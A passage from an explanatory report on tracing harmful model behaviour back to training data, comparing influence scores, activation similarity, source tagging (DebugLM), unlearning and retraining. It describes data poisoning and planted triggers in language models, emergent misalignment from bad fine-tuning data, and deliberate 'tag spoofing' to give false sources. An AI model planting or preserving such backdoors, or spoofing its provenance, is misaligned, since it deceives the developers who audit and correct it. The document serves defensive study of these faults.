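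The researchers collected 150 prompts that triggered the fault. For each prompt, they ran a harmful reply and a harmless one through the model from before preference training, then averaged the differences in its internal activity. They calculated the same difference between the accepted and rejected answers in every training pair, and flagged as suspects the pairs whose difference pointed in the direction closest to that average. This is still a form of similarity search, so the evidence that these pairs caused the fault comes from the retraining.

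The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful replies. The original rate was 7.63%.

| How the removed pairs were chosen | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Similar internal activity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Similar gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Toxicity ratings from a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

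Removing 30,000 suspect pairs cut the rate by more than half, while removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. This is good evidence that the suspect pairs were a cause. The ranking of the three selection methods is less certain, because the reported error margins cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and results from the random removals alone differ by 1.5 percentage points.

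Many of the top suspects were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as accepted and the refusal as rejected. Swapping the labels of 30,000 suspects lowered the rate further, to 1.66%. But swapping 30,000 random labels also lowered it, to 4.96%, so part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Both swaps also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%.

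Provenance records made another repair possible. Twenty language models had written the answers, and some supplied an unusually large share of the suspect examples. Removing all data from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful replies to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on the ranking method. The main results don't include a comparison run that removed four other models' data, so they don't show how much of the reduction was specific to the over-represented models.

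#### Bad examples with unequal effects

Paulo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to test questions were harmful. To measure the behaviour, they had another model rate ten answers to each question, then used the ratings to weight the answers' gradients. They trained 12 models for each filtering condition.

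Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but removing the most influential examples still left most of the fault in place.

A separate test shows that recognising harmful text is different from finding the text that affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a model on half good and half bad advice. WildGuard, a safety classifier, told the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Influence scores did less well, at 0.917, but filtering by them changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings.

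The most influential examples also varied between models. Other models' scores generally filtered OLMo's data less effectively than OLMo's own scores, so the refund team should repeat the attribution if it changes its base model.

### Training a model to name its sources

DebugLM takes a different approach, which requires preparation before training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give every dataset its own tag and train the model on two versions of each example. One is the ordinary request and answer. The other has a debug marker before the request and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training objective is

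L = L_standard + β · L_debug

where L_standard is the error on the ordinary version, L_debug is the error on the tagged version, and β sets how much the tagging counts. Later, a developer who puts the marker before a question gets an answer followed by a tag.

The developer therefore needs to control training and have a correct source label for every example. DebugLM can't be added to a finished model without further training. If the refund team's mixing script has dropped the source column, the team has no tags to teach the model.

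Two models with 8 billion weights, each trained on five datasets, named the right dataset for about 96% of new questions. A separate classifier with only a billion weights scored about 98%. The classifier had no part in producing the answers, so a model can pass this test by recognising which dataset a question and answer resemble. Passing doesn't show that the named dataset caused the answer. The main experiments also don't include retraining without the named dataset.

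DebugLM did better than text matching when the model could answer only with a letter, which left the matching methods almost no text to compare. But the question could still reveal the answer's source.

In another test, each question combined facts from two sources. The researchers sampled ten replies and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them, even alongside wrong tags. The models succeeded more than 99% of the time but answered correctly only 30% and 21% of the time, so they usually named the right sources for the facts in the question even when the answer was wrong.

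The refund assistant would be a harder test because its staff, vendor, public and generated examples may all cover returns. A 60-day answer learned from the generated examples could get the vendor's tag if the customer's question resembles those in the vendor's examples. An answer copied from a retrieved chunk or learned in pretraining might also get one of the fine-tuning tags. Mo and colleagues also warn about deliberate "tag spoofing", in which someone fine-tunes a model to give false tags. A tag is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but the team should check it by retraining without the dataset.

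### Whether unlearning removes poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods as ways to remove the effects of poison without retraining. They used an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model, and gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training. No method consistently matched retraining without the poison.

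In one test, poison had lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, instead reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. But further training on clean data typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs.

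Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean examples, so undoing their effect takes more computation. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse the change.

The usual check on unlearning, which tests whether the model's error on a deleted example is suspiciously low, can miss this failure. Most of the methods did well on it. The researchers then used training images with known random noise added and looked for traces of that noise in the model after unlearning. None of the methods had fully removed the traces. A team that tries unlearning should therefore test for the planted behaviour, using the trigger if it is known.

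*RapidUn* (2025) uses influence estimates to guide unlearning. On Llama-3-8B, with a trigger planted in about 10% of the training data, it left a lower attack success rate than the other approximate methods it was compared with. The paper still treats retraining on the cleaned data as the stronger reference, though retraining takes more compute.

An unlearned behaviour may also come back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that could no longer answer any of the questions they had been made to forget. Most regained some of that knowledge after fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, also concludes that methods based on gradient ascent often suppress information without erasing it. These findings concern facts rather than backdoors, but they are a reason to repeat the tests after every later round of fine-tuning.

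*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", also says that existing methods often fail to remove poison, but it relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments and so adds no independent evidence. It explains that poison is a demanding test because a backdoor is a behaviour that a model derives from its examples, so the model can stop reproducing the examples and still have the backdoor.

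Retraining works only if the team finds enough of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that defenders often identify only part of it, and the examples they miss can plant the trigger again during retraining. Discarding every example from the suspect vendor is therefore safer than removing only those that a detector or ranking flagged.

### What each repair costs

Deleting a bad chunk from the index takes seconds, but finding and removing a bad training example takes much longer. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking their 378,341 pairs cost $30 with the activity comparison, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as judge. These figures don't include the retraining needed to check each ranking.

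If one fine-tuning run takes six hours, three runs without the suspect examples and three without randomly chosen ones take 36 hours. That is practical for many teams. Because the bad data entered during fine-tuning, they can restart from the untouched base model. If the poison was in the base model's pretraining data, only that model's developer can retrain without it, which costs far more.

### Hard cases

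#### Many examples that each contribute a little

In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, removing a random 1,180 of the 5,900 examples barely changed the model's behaviour, so removing any single example would have had no measurable effect. But many different small groups of examples were each enough to cause the fault. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295 examples, produced slightly more harmful answers than training on the full set.

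Adding up individual influence scores can underestimate the effect of removing several examples together. Suppose the toy model averages two examples of 30 days and two of 60 to get 45. Each 60-day example has an influence of 3.75 days, so the estimated effect of removing both is 7.5 days, but the true effect is 15. When contributions are small and spread out, or when no single poisoned example looks bad, it makes more sense to test whole batches or sources.

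#### Two sources that are each sufficient

Suppose the vendor's examples and the generated examples each contain enough 60-day answers to teach the model that figure. Removing only one set then shows no effect, as when the index and the weights both hold the old policy. An influence function can fail here too, because once the model has learned the 60-day answer well, its error on those examples is close to zero and so are their gradients, which makes their influence look small.

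The team can find both causes by removing the sources together. It can then divide responsibility between them with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages each source's effect over every order in which the team could add the sources. The vendor's examples introduce the fault if added first and change nothing if added second, so their average share is one half, and the generated examples get the other half.

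Four fine-tuning sources have 16 possible combinations. One is the base model without fine-tuning, so the team would need 15 training runs. For ten vendor batches it would need 1,023, and for individual examples the calculation is impossible in practice. Equal shares for two sources also don't mean that removing one fixes half the problem, because the team has to remove or correct both.

#### A behaviour caused by missing data

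An attribution method can rank only the examples it receives. When Anthropic left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's fine-tuning, such a method could not have identified the missing data as the cause of the resulting fault. It would still have ranked some examples highest, perhaps ordinary ones that teach the model to follow system prompts. Removing those might have reduced the fault, but could also have made the model worse at following legitimate instructions.

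Paulo and colleagues' filtering shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Removing the least influential examples made harmful answers more common. An investigator who received only the filtered dataset could rank every example in it without finding the cause, because the examples whose removal caused the increase would be missing.

To test whether missing data caused a behaviour, the team can retrain with the candidate dataset restored, then retrain with an equal number of unrelated examples instead, and compare the results. The influence formula can also estimate the effect of an example that wasn't in the training set, which helps the team choose between several candidates. But someone first has to suspect what is missing, for instance after checking the manifest.
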